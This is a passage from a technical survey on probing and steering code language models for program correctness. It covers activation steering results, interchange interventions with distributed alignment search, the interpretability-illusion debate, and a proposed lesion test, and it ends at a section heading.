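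## Steering experiments: adding a correctness direction

Deleting a direction tests whether a model needs it, while steering tests whether adding more of it changes the output. If one direction separates passing programs from failing ones, pushing the activations towards the passing side might make the model write better programs. Two papers from 2026 tried this, and one reports large gains while the other found none.

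### What steering can show

A steering hook adds the same vector to the residual stream at each chosen position while the model generates:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is how strongly it is added. A positive α moves the activations towards the passing side and a negative α towards the failing side. If the output changes as predicted, and random directions of the same size don't have the same effect, adding v can change the output.

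Steering along the correctness direction v can change the program a model writes even if the model doesn't normally use v. Suppose a neuron in a later layer switches on only when the activations extend more than 5 units along v, and in ordinary runs they never extend more than 1. Steering with α = 10 turns the neuron on and changes the program.

Correctness is also an odd target for steering with a fixed direction, because no particular token means "correct" when a model is writing a program. The right token depends on the task. In contrast, stimulating a column in MT moved a monkey's reports towards one particular answer, such as "up". Steering works better on choices that stay the same from task to task. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, made three code models much more likely to write in a chosen language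 or use a chosen library, often even when the prompt asked for the alternative. But *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that steering's effects vary greatly between behaviours and can be the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

The effect on pass@1 combines repairs and damage:

change in pass@1 = (1 − p) × f − p × b

where p is the starting pass@1, f is the share of failing programs that steering fixes, and b is the share of passing programs that it breaks. Steering can therefore fix some programs and still lower pass@1, as Tahimic and Cheng's success direction did.

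### Gains on Qwen2.5-Coder

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extracts a correctness direction from two of Alibaba's open code models and tests it on MBPP+. It reports that adding the direction made the models solve tasks they had failed, and subtracting it made them fail tasks they had solved.

| Model | Largest gain in pass@1 from adding | Largest loss from subtracting |
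|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 11.7% |

The abstract does not specify whether these percentages are percentage points or relative changes, but either would be a large effect for one fixed vector. For a model that starts at 60 per cent, a gain of 15.6 points would raise pass@1 to 75.6 per cent and require steering to fix at least 39 per cent of the failing programs, even if it broke no passing ones. A relative gain of 15.6 per cent would raise pass@1 to 69.4 per cent and require fixing at least 23 per cent of the failing programs.

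Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects on pass@1. This is good evidence that the direction itself matters, since an arbitrary disturbance would tend to lower pass@1 whether it was added or subtracted. However, the paper reports gains of "as much as" these amounts, so they are the best results from a set of settings, and selecting them can exaggerate the effect.

A rough calculation shows how large a gain can arise by chance from picking the best of several steering settings. Suppose steering has no real benefit but changes the outcome on 80 of 400 tasks, equally often for better and for worse. The net change then has a standard deviation of √80, or about 9 tasks (2.2 percentage points), and the best of 20 independent settings would show a gain of about 4 points. With 50 tasks, 10 of which change, the gain would be about 12 points. MBPP+ has almost 400 tasks, so selection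 alone could hardly produce an 11-point gain on the whole benchmark, but it could on a small part of it. The abstract does not give the number of tasks, the layer, the strength or any result for random directions.

The paper concludes that a one-dimensional subspace mediates correctness. Steering cannot establish this, as Cho and colleagues point out about their own experiments. Successful steering along one direction at one layer does not show how many dimensions the mechanism occupies, or what the direction changed. If many of the small model's failures came from incomplete code or bad formatting, steering towards tidy, complete programs would raise pass@1 without helping the model choose a better algorithm. Sorting the repaired programs by their original fault would separate these cases.

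### Correctness signals in diffusion models

Miglani and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked response and fill it in over a series of denoising steps instead of writing from left to right. Many positions can still change halfway through, so a correctness signal could in principle appear early enough to act on.

They trained difference-of-means probes on six diffusion models, the largest with about 102 billion parameters. Peak within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for LLaDA-flash.

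To rule out style as an explanation for the probe's performance, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, and compared versions that still passed their tests with versions that failed after the same kind of change. Both versions had been edited, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting an edit. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.670 on 392 altered programs from MBPP+ and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+.

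The probes did not consistently beat the model's own confidence. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple measure of how concentrated the token probabilities were scored 0.838, but this comparison used only 95 attempts at 19 tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the average confidence measure scored 0.703. Two other left-to-right models gave mixed results on software-engineering tasks, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.56 for GLM-4.5-Air, so the signal is not unique to diffusion models.

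Miglani and colleagues also added random noise to DiffuCoder's activations. The probe's AUROC fell, while pass@1 stayed fairly steady over the range they tested. This could happen even if the model uses the correctness signal, because noise may disrupt the probe's ranking of attempts more easily than it changes the programs. The noise pointed in a different direction for each attempt, so it raised some attempts' probe scores and lowered others', which scrambled the ranking. A token in a program changes only if the noise is large enough to make another token score highest. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model can write code without the signal.

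They also acknowledge that they chose the best layer using the same scores they report, and that their resampling procedure did not give valid confidence intervals, so they make no claims about statistical significance.

### Steering DiffuCoder

In their first steering experiment, Miglani and colleagues compared the probe direction with ten random directions of the same length.

| Intervention | Pass@1 |
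|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random directions, average | 0.429 |
| Towards passing | 0.388 |
| Towards failing | 0.298 |

Pushing towards the failing side lowered pass@1 much more than a random push did, so the direction does affect the output. But pushing towards the passing side also lowered pass@1. The paper does not report how many tasks this experiment used.

A second experiment tested eleven conditions on 30 tasks. At every denoising step, Miglani and colleagues added a vector 0.4 times as long as the average activation vector. In some conditions they added it at every position in the response, and in others only at positions that were still masked. They trained a separate vector to raise the probability of the tokens in reference solutions.

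| Vector | Positions | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing | All | 14 | 24 |
| Towards passing | Masked only | 15 | 25 |
| Towards failing | All | 5 | 16 |
| Towards failing | Masked only | 10 | 21 |
| Random | All | 15 | 22 |
| Random, reversed | All | 14 | 24 |
| Random | Masked only | 16 | 25 |
| Trained | All | 5 | 9 |
| Trained, reversed | All | 15 | 27 |
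| Trained | Masked only | 7 | 12 |

The push towards failing again stands out from the random ones. Ten fewer programs passed and ten fewer compiled, so much of the damage may have been broken syntax rather than faulty logic. The trained vector also did badly, but Miglani and colleagues fitted it to only two groups of four reference solutions, and it may not have generalised beyond them.

The evidence that steering doesn't help is weaker than the evidence that it harms. Each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a real gain of 11 points would mean passing only about three more tasks. If steering changed the outcome on six tasks, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 tasks. The experiment could therefore easily miss an effect as large as the one the ICML paper reports for the 7B model. In an earlier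 run, the number of passes varied even between repeated tests without steering.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two papers may both be right, because they tested different models in different ways. The most obvious difference is how they chose the steering strength. The gains on Qwen2.5-Coder are the largest observed, whereas the 30-task experiment on DiffuCoder used a single, large strength. Adding a vector at right angles to the activations and 0.4 times as long rotates them by about 22 degrees. If steering helps at low strength and harms performance at high strength, a test at one high strength would find only the harm.

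Diffusion may make this worse, because the hook pushed DiffuCoder's activations at each of 32 denoising steps, including at positions the model had already filled in. When Miglani and colleagues pushed only the masked positions, the loss from the failing direction fell from ten tasks to five, and the small loss from the passing direction disappeared. Steering still produced no gain, so excessive editing explains at most part of the conflict.

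The directions may also differ in content. Miglani and colleagues subtracted each task's average activations before fitting the follow-up probes, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. If the Qwen direction came from passing and failing programs for different tasks, it could include difficulty, and steering towards "easy" might make the model write simpler programs. Applying Miglani and colleagues' random directions and task-centred probe to the Qwen models, with the steering strength chosen on separate tasks, would test several of these explanations.

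### Why harm is easier than repair

Neither paper's losses are surprising, because almost any large enough disturbance can break a program. Suppose a program depends on 20 decisions, and a push has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing each one. If any one change makes the program fail, a passing program still passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the push breaks about 64 per cent of passing programs.

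Now suppose a program fails because one of the 20 decisions is wrong, and only one of the four alternatives to that choice is right. To fix the program, the push has to change that decision to the right alternative and leave the other 19 unchanged. The probability is 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.5 per cent. The odds are better for real programs, since many changes are harmless and most tasks have several correct solutions, but the imbalance remains.

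A direction could beat these odds if it favoured the right alternative. But Miglani and colleagues argue that failing programs all get the same label even though their errors differ. One needs a different boundary condition, another an added update and a third a new algorithm. Averaging over them can cancel out the information that a repair needs.

For example, suppose the activations consisted of two numbers. In every task, the first number is 0.5 higher for the passing attempt than for the failing one. The second number is 3 higher in half the tasks and 3 lower in the other half, because those errors need the opposite correction. A probe that reads the first number orders every pair correctly, so its within-problem AUROC is 1.0. But the average difference is (0.5, 0), since the +3s and −3s cancel. Steering along it therefore leaves the second number unchanged, although repairing each failure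 requires changing that number by 3.

In this example, each task's difference is nearly at right angles to the average difference, with a cosine of 0.16. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of alignment as a possible predictor of whether steering will work. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* likewise finds that a probe's accuracy is not enough to predict success and that the direction must also be geometrically coherent. If alignment does predict success, the two papers could disagree because the repairs were more similar to one another in one model than in the other.

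A direction fitted to repairs would be more natural to steer with than one fitted to pass and fail labels, but Di Cicco's model repaired too few programs to estimate a repair direction.

### Errors with a common fix

Steering should work better when many failures have the same cause. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how models predict the type of a variable, such as "string" or "integer". They found evidence that the models had learned a general mechanism for predicting types, which often failed to activate on unfamiliar programs. Steering corrected such errors in five models by activating this mechanism, which was shared between Python and TypeScript. *CodeCircuit* (2026) also reports fixing faulty logic with targeted interventions, based on maps of how a model's internal components contribute to its output.

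Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a security direction and a correctness direction at once. They computed the correctness direction from pairs of secure programs in which only one program worked. They switched off attention heads one at a time to find which ones most influenced the preference for each property, then added each direction to the corresponding heads. For security, a head's influence was almost unrelated to how well a probe could decode the property from it.

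Across five kinds of security flaw, correctness rose by 7.5 percentage points on average, but the changes ranged from −11.5 to +35.3. The largest gain was on 51 tasks that involved loading data safely. The model's programs were correct on 58.8 per cent of these tasks without steering, 54.9 per cent with the security direction alone and 94.1 per cent with both the security and correctness directions. In this category, the secure and insecure programs used for the security direction mostly differed in the same way, with a safer function replacing a dangerous one. This fits the idea that steering works best when one change fixes many programs.

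The averages probably make steering look somewhat better than it is, because Yan and Yao chose the settings on the evaluation tasks. When they chose the settings on separate data, the steered model still had a higher combined score for security and correctness than the unsteered model on four of the five flaws. Another language model judged whether the programs were correct. Unit tests were available for three of the flaws and showed each change going in the same direction as the model's judgments did.

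### Hardware code

The best-documented gains in code correctness come from hardware design. Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *CASS-RTL*, asked models to write descriptions of digital circuits and checked them by simulation. They compared two kinds of steering. Inference-time intervention, an earlier method, adds a fixed correctness direction to selected attention heads. Their own method pulls the heads' outputs towards the average for correct programs. The table shows the share of tasks solved by a single program:

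| Model and benchmark | No steering | Fixed directions | Pull towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, VerilogEval | 18.2% | 24.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, VerilogEval | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, CVDP | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, CVDP | 10.2% | 12.8% | 16.6% |

These gains are comparable to those reported for MBPP+, and the fixed directions also helped in three of the four comparisons. It is less clear that correctness information produced them. Akyash and colleagues' method works within a subspace of the selected heads' outputs. If x is the current position in that subspace and μ is the average for correct programs, the method replaces x with

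x' = x + 0.3 × (μ − x) = 0.7x + 0.3μ

The push is therefore partly an ablation, since it removes 30 per cent of the variation in the subspace. The subspace may also have little to do with correctness. Akyash and colleagues split the programs into correct and incorrect groups and subtracted each group's average from its members before looking for the directions of greatest variation. This removed the difference between the two averages, so the directions they found show how programs vary within each group.

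As a control, they switched off the selected heads and, separately, the same number of random heads. Switching off the selected heads did more damage, so those heads matter for writing hardware code. But they did not steer along random directions or towards the average of the incorrect programs. Either test would have shown whether the gain depended on moving towards correct programs. They also report that steering produced valid syntax more often. Syntax errors are a plausible example of a failure with a common fix, especially in a language the models have seen less often than Python.

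### Factual answers

The evidence with the best random controls comes from factual questions. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. They added the probe's direction at every token position and varied the strength from −5 to +5. The error rate fell steadily from 61 per cent at one end of this range to 52 per cent at the other, compared with 56 per cent without steering. Over the same range, random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3 points. Across six models, the probe directions changed the error rate by between 2.8 and 10 points.

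Here the benefit and the harm were about equal, at four and five points. TruthfulQA may suit steering unusually well because each question has both a true answer and a familiar false one. If the model has learned both, steering only has to make the true answer more likely than the false one, whereas when a model writes a failing program, there is usually no correct program that it was almost as likely to write. Steering could also lower the error rate by making the model more cautious, without helping it find the true answer.

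Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no such benefit. They asked 500 trivia questions of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. They then steered each model at the last position before the answer, using six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. Roy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the direction has no causal role or whether they set up the intervention badly.

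The second explanation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The correction rate remained zero even with random sampling. Resampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a rate of exactly zero suggests a fault in the intervention or the scoring. The experiment also had no positive control, such as a direction already known to change the models' behaviour. The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in five of the seven models, the model's confidence predicted errors better than the probe did.

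### A search with every direction available

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) report a much more thorough null result in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a small, 3-million-parameter transformer to play Countdown, writing out each arithmetic step and backtracking when it reached a dead end. For example, given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model could multiply 10 by 50 to get 500, then subtract 75. Because the game is so simple, the researchers could label every intermediate state exactly.

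By the end of the solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with three kinds of direction: the probe's weights, the difference of means, and a vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, position and strength, chose settings on separate problems, and compared each steered solution with an unsteered one for the same problem.

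None of the main attention-head settings fixed more than 5 of 256 problems. Steering with the difference of means fixed 5 and broke 4, and steering with the trained vector fixed 5 and broke 3. Steering all 22 heads with the probe's direction fixed 3 and broke 7. Steering more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The interventions also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

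Unlike the 30-task test on DiffuCoder, this experiment can exclude large gains. For the trained vector, a net gain of 2 problems with 8 changed outcomes gives an upper limit of roughly 8 problems, or 3 per cent. Because the trained vector failed too, a wrong choice of direction by the probe can't be the only reason steering failed. But the model is tiny and has learned a single game, and each puzzle needs its own numbers and operations, so this may be close to the worst case for adding a fixed vector.

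### Steering when the model can find the answer

Steering may fail to help a model only because the model doesn't know the answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) largely avoids this problem by studying medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least 60 per cent of sampled attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these failures from others only modestly better than chance.

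Liu tried 29 steering settings on up to 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The hooks that applied the steering worked, since steering with a refusal direction changed how often the model refused. The steering was also strong enough to matter, changing 38 to 56 per cent of answers in the three settings that Liu examined in detail. For two kinds of steering, there were 2 to 3.6 wrong changes for every correction.

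Adding the direction that points from all wrong answers towards right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, a larger loss than in DiffuCoder. The model also chose one of the multiple-choice options more often, as expected when the same vector is added for every question regardless of which option is right.

Deleting the direction for these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to depend on something along this direction. Liu suggests that the failure signal overlaps with the computation that produces the answer, but accepts that the direction could instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning. Either would explain how a direction can affect the output without being useful for improving it.

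A small neural network that adjusted its edit to each input did slightly better than any fixed vector. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. This supports the view that a useful edit has to depend on the question. However, a trained network adds its own computation, so part of the gain may come from what the network learned rather than from information already in the model.

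## Swapping the model's verdict on a program

A verdict is easier to test than a program because the model gives it in one token. "Yes" also means the same thing for every task, unlike the right next token in a program. Researchers can therefore copy part of the activations from the model's run on a program it accepts into its run on a program it rejects, and see whether the answer changes to "Yes".

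### Interchange interventions

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. The researcher edits the *base* run using activations from the *source* run. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges) compares it to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run then produces the second run's output, the variable controls that output.

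Copying a whole activation vector also copies everything else it records about the source program, such as its task and length. A more specific test copies only the part that lies along a chosen direction w of length 1:

h' = h_base + [w·(h_source − h_base)]w

For a subspace spanned by several orthogonal directions, the formula has one such term per direction. If the directions are the columns of a matrix R, the formula becomes h' = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

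For example, let the activations hold two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the later layers answer "Yes" when the projection onto w is positive. A rejected program has h_base = (1, −2), with a projection of −1. An accepted program has h_source = (3, 1.5), with a projection of 3. The difference is 4, so

h' = (1, −2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 1.2)

The projection of h' onto w is 3, as in the accepted program, and the model now outputs "Yes". The projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w, is still 2, as in the rejected program.

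### Distributed alignment search

The researcher still has to find w. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the directions from the swaps themselves. For verdicts it works like this:

1. Choose a base program, a source program and a provisional set of directions.
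2. Swap the part of the activations that lies along those directions, and let the later layers compute the verdict.
3. Adjust the directions so that the source's verdict becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat with many pairs, then test the directions on new pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of test swaps that produce the intended answer. When both members of a pair have the same verdict, the swap should leave the answer unchanged. If half the pairs were like this, a swap that did nothing would score 50 per cent.

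Unlike a probe, this search learns to change the output, so high swap accuracy shows that editing the subspace can change the verdict.

### Two models judging their own programs

Campos and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open code model from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote ten programs per task for BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. The model then read each task again with one of its own programs and had to answer "Yes" or "No" in a single token. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of this prompt, just before the answer.

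The models judged programs poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 57 to 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Campos and colleagues calculated this by averaging the share of passing programs that a model accepted and the share of failing programs that it rejected, to allow for the different numbers of each. The models erred in different directions. The reported percentages imply that Qwen3-Coder accepted about 82 per cent of its correct programs on BigCodeBench and 65 per cent of its wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss accepted only about half of its correct programs and a quarter of its wrong ones. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, and letting it do so on a sample of 498 programs raised its balanced accuracy from 62 to 68 per cent.

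A predictor can therefore have two different targets. Program correctness is whether the program passes its tests, and verdict correctness is whether the model judged it correctly:

| | Model answers "Yes" | Model answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
| Program fails | Verdict wrong | Verdict right |

Campos and colleagues searched for a six-dimensional subspace at each of several layers. Swap accuracy reached 95 per cent in both models, at layers 39 to 43 in Qwen3-Coder and between layers 17 and 21 in gpt-oss. Swapping the six numbers in this subspace, out of thousands at that layer, was enough to transfer a verdict from one program to another, usually one for a different task.

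This is good evidence that the subspace can control the verdict, but it doesn't show what information the subspace holds. The search used only programs that the model had judged correctly, so every accepted program passed its tests and every rejected one failed. Suppose a model accepts every program that contains comments. Among the programs it judges correctly, all the passing ones have comments and all the failing ones don't. Swapping the model's record of whether a program has comments would then transfer the verdict perfectly, even though the model never checked whether the code works.

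### Control of the verdict and prediction of its correctness

If the subspace held a real assessment of the program, it should help predict which verdicts are right. Campos and colleagues tested this with two methods from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which developed them for tasks in ordinary language. The first, counterfactual simulation, copies a program's subspace activations into the runs on 16 other programs and measures how consistently those runs produce the first program's verdict. The second, the value probe, learns to tell "Yes" from "No" directly from the subspace's six numbers. The further the probe's output is from an even split, the higher the method's confidence in the verdict.

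Huang and colleagues had found that such methods predict correctness better than others when the test data differ from the training data. For code, Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on programs in another of these languages, for tasks that had not appeared in training. The table gives the average AUROC over the six language pairs:

| Predictor | Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Verdict, gpt-oss | Program, Qwen3-Coder | Program, gpt-oss |
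|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.755 | 0.691 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.790 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.806 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.810 | 0.666 |

At predicting Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe beat the best method that did not use the subspace by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021. Simulating the swaps was no better than reading the six numbers. Random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the low number of dimensions does not explain the gain. Neither method based on the subspace significantly beat the best alternative at predicting gpt-oss's verdicts, or at predicting program correctness in either model. All three trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

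The difference between control and prediction is clearest in the results for individual layers of gpt-oss. At layers 11 and 13, swap accuracy was only 54 to 64 per cent, yet the value probe predicted whether verdicts were correct in a new language with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for random subspaces. At layers 17 to 21, swap accuracy was 91 to 95 per cent, but the value probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, no better than that of random subspaces.

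A likely explanation is that the model's answer is already fixed by the later layers. The search can succeed there by finding the directions that hold "Yes" or "No", and the value probe then measures little more than the model's confidence in that answer. Confidence was nearly useless for gpt-oss, with an AUROC of 0.54. But the late layers of Qwen3-Coder remained informative, so high swap accuracy doesn't show whether a layer holds useful information.

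Even the better predictions mostly reflected differences between tasks. Under language shift, the AUROC for program correctness was between 0.67 and 0.81 across all the predictors when Campos and colleagues pooled different tasks, but the within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs for the same task, was between 0.58 and 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only the task, before the model had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.891 in the language it was trained on, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the activations during judging. Predictions of verdict correctness were also much better at identifying tasks on which the model was an unreliable judge than at identifying which of its verdicts on a given task were wrong.

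### Probes that follow the model's judgement

An ordinary probe trained on correctness labels can also track the model's verdict. Campos and colleagues cite evidence for this from *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), which studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors.

Each model answered every question eight times. For each question that received both right and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each and asked the model whether it believed them. Lu recorded the activations at the end of the answer, before this second question, and kept only pairs in which the model was at least 70 per cent sure of both judgements. The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. Among these, a direction that tracks correctness should score the right answers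 higher, while one that tracks the model's judgement should score the wrong answers higher.

Lu computed a difference-of-means direction on one subject from correctness labels alone and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to give higher scores to the wrong answers that the model had endorsed, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

A simple example shows how correctness labels can produce such a direction. Suppose the only information about correctness in the activations is a number that is 1 if the model will endorse the answer and 0 if it won't. If the model endorses 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, this number predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on correctness would therefore use it, and would be wrong about every answer the model misjudges.

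Lu also tried to separate the two signals by comparing right and wrong answers that had received the same judgement. On new questions about the same subject, the resulting correctness direction beat chance on the misjudged answers in only one of eight cases. The corresponding judgement direction beat chance in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. Removing the effects of answer length and token probability did not change the pattern across subjects.

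The misjudged answers are hard cases, because a wrong answer that a model confidently endorses probably resembles a right one. The activations may therefore still contain other information about correctness. Lu did not study code or intervene on the activations, but the code models disagreed with the tests often enough for the same problem to arise, and a probe's overall AUROC would not reveal it.

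### The dormant-pathway objection

A more basic objection is that a swap may change the verdict by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a tiny network. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), from an input x and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore equals x, and all of the signal passes through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

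Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. Copying the third number changes the output to 5, as it should. But suppose the researcher swaps along a direction that points equally along the first and second numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along it because their first numbers differ, and the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

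The output matches that of a successful swap, but the change came through the second, dormant number, which is zero in every ordinary run. The difference in the disconnected number activated it. Distributed alignment search could easily find such a direction, because it selects directions only by whether they have the right effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like one where John gives a drink to Mary. They swapped the information about which name comes first, to make the model favour the wrong name. They swapped activations in the residual stream and inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

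| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step reads | 14% | 128% |

Inside the MLP, copying everything had no useful effect, but copying one direction removed almost half the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when they dropped the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same test. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on its output, so those dimensions can hold information that the output doesn't depend on. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers computed at a position has to pass through it.

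### Replies to the objection

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a direction that changes the output reveals a fact about the network even if the network never uses it that way on ordinary inputs. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to learn what a network can be made to do, but it doesn't help determine whether the model uses correctness information when nobody edits its activations.

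They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the third number is the true carrier of the signal. If the researcher keeps only the part of its direction that affects the output, without rescaling that part to length 1, a swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same procedure gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, which is closer to 5. If the researcher does rescale, both directions give 5. The test therefore can't identify the true carrier in this network, with or without rescaling, though it may still work in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has hundreds of dimensions.

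The experimental evidence is also disputed. Wu and colleagues point out that the learned direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only about 4 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component among several can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and say that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

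### Whole-state swaps as a control

A simple control is to copy the entire activation vector at the same position and layer. This requires no training, so it shows how much the model's ordinary activations at that point can change the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the effect of a single learned direction with that of the whole vector at 18,221 sites in six small models, on tasks such as grammatical agreement and sentiment. The learned direction changed the output significantly more at 16,489 of those sites.

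Swapping part of a vector can change the output more than swapping all of it if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. Suppose the base and source differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because the edit also changes the second number, which is the same in both runs. A search that rewards larger effects will select this direction over (1, 0), even though (1, 0) is the actual difference. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared.

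In one example, the researchers swapped activations at a verb in the middle layers while the model read a film review. Copying the whole vector had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the review with one of the opposite sentiment, while copying only the component along the learned direction had 86 per cent. When they held the later attention patterns at their values from the base run, the effect of the learned direction also fell to 9 per cent. Swapping along that direction had therefore worked mainly by making later positions attend to the verb more than they normally would.

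The comparison measures only the size of an effect. In the tiny network, the illusory direction and the whole vector both change the output to 5, so the control would not detect the illusion. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect (141 per cent) than the whole vector (124 per cent).

Campos and colleagues took precautions that partly answer the objection. They swapped activations in the residual stream, trained on many programs, measured swap accuracy on new pairs, and used only linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that unrestricted nonlinear transformations gave swap accuracies above 80 per cent even in untrained models with random weights.

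Their comparison with random subspaces is less relevant to this objection, because it tested how well a probe could read each subspace. An illusory direction would probably pass that test, because its disconnected part differs between accepted and rejected programs. A probe can read the verdict from that part even though it doesn't affect the answer.

They do not report swapping the whole vector. Doing so in the late layers would probably transfer the verdict nearly every time, because the model computes its answer from that position. If so, the 95 per cent swap accuracy would be no higher than the accuracy of swapping the ordinary activations. But when both swaps nearly always succeed, their accuracies can be similar even if their effects differ in size, so the comparison should also measure how far each swap moves the scores of "Yes" and "No".

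## Design of a lesion test for a code correctness probe

None of the code studies described so far combines all the steps of a sound lesion test. Tahimic and Cheng, for example, counted the programs that their ablation broke but did not check whether correctness was still decodable afterwards. The experiment that follows is a proposal. It assembles existing methods to test whether a code model uses correctness information while it writes a program, and its numbers are illustrative except where they come from a named study. The researcher:

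1. lets the model begin a program, and trains a probe to predict from the activations whether the finished program will pass its tests
2. erases the signal until a newly trained probe can no longer find it
3. compares the programs that the intact and lesioned models write from the same beginning
4. repeats the comparison with control lesions, with a lesion of a different property, and with the signal inserted instead of removed

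### The output and the reading point

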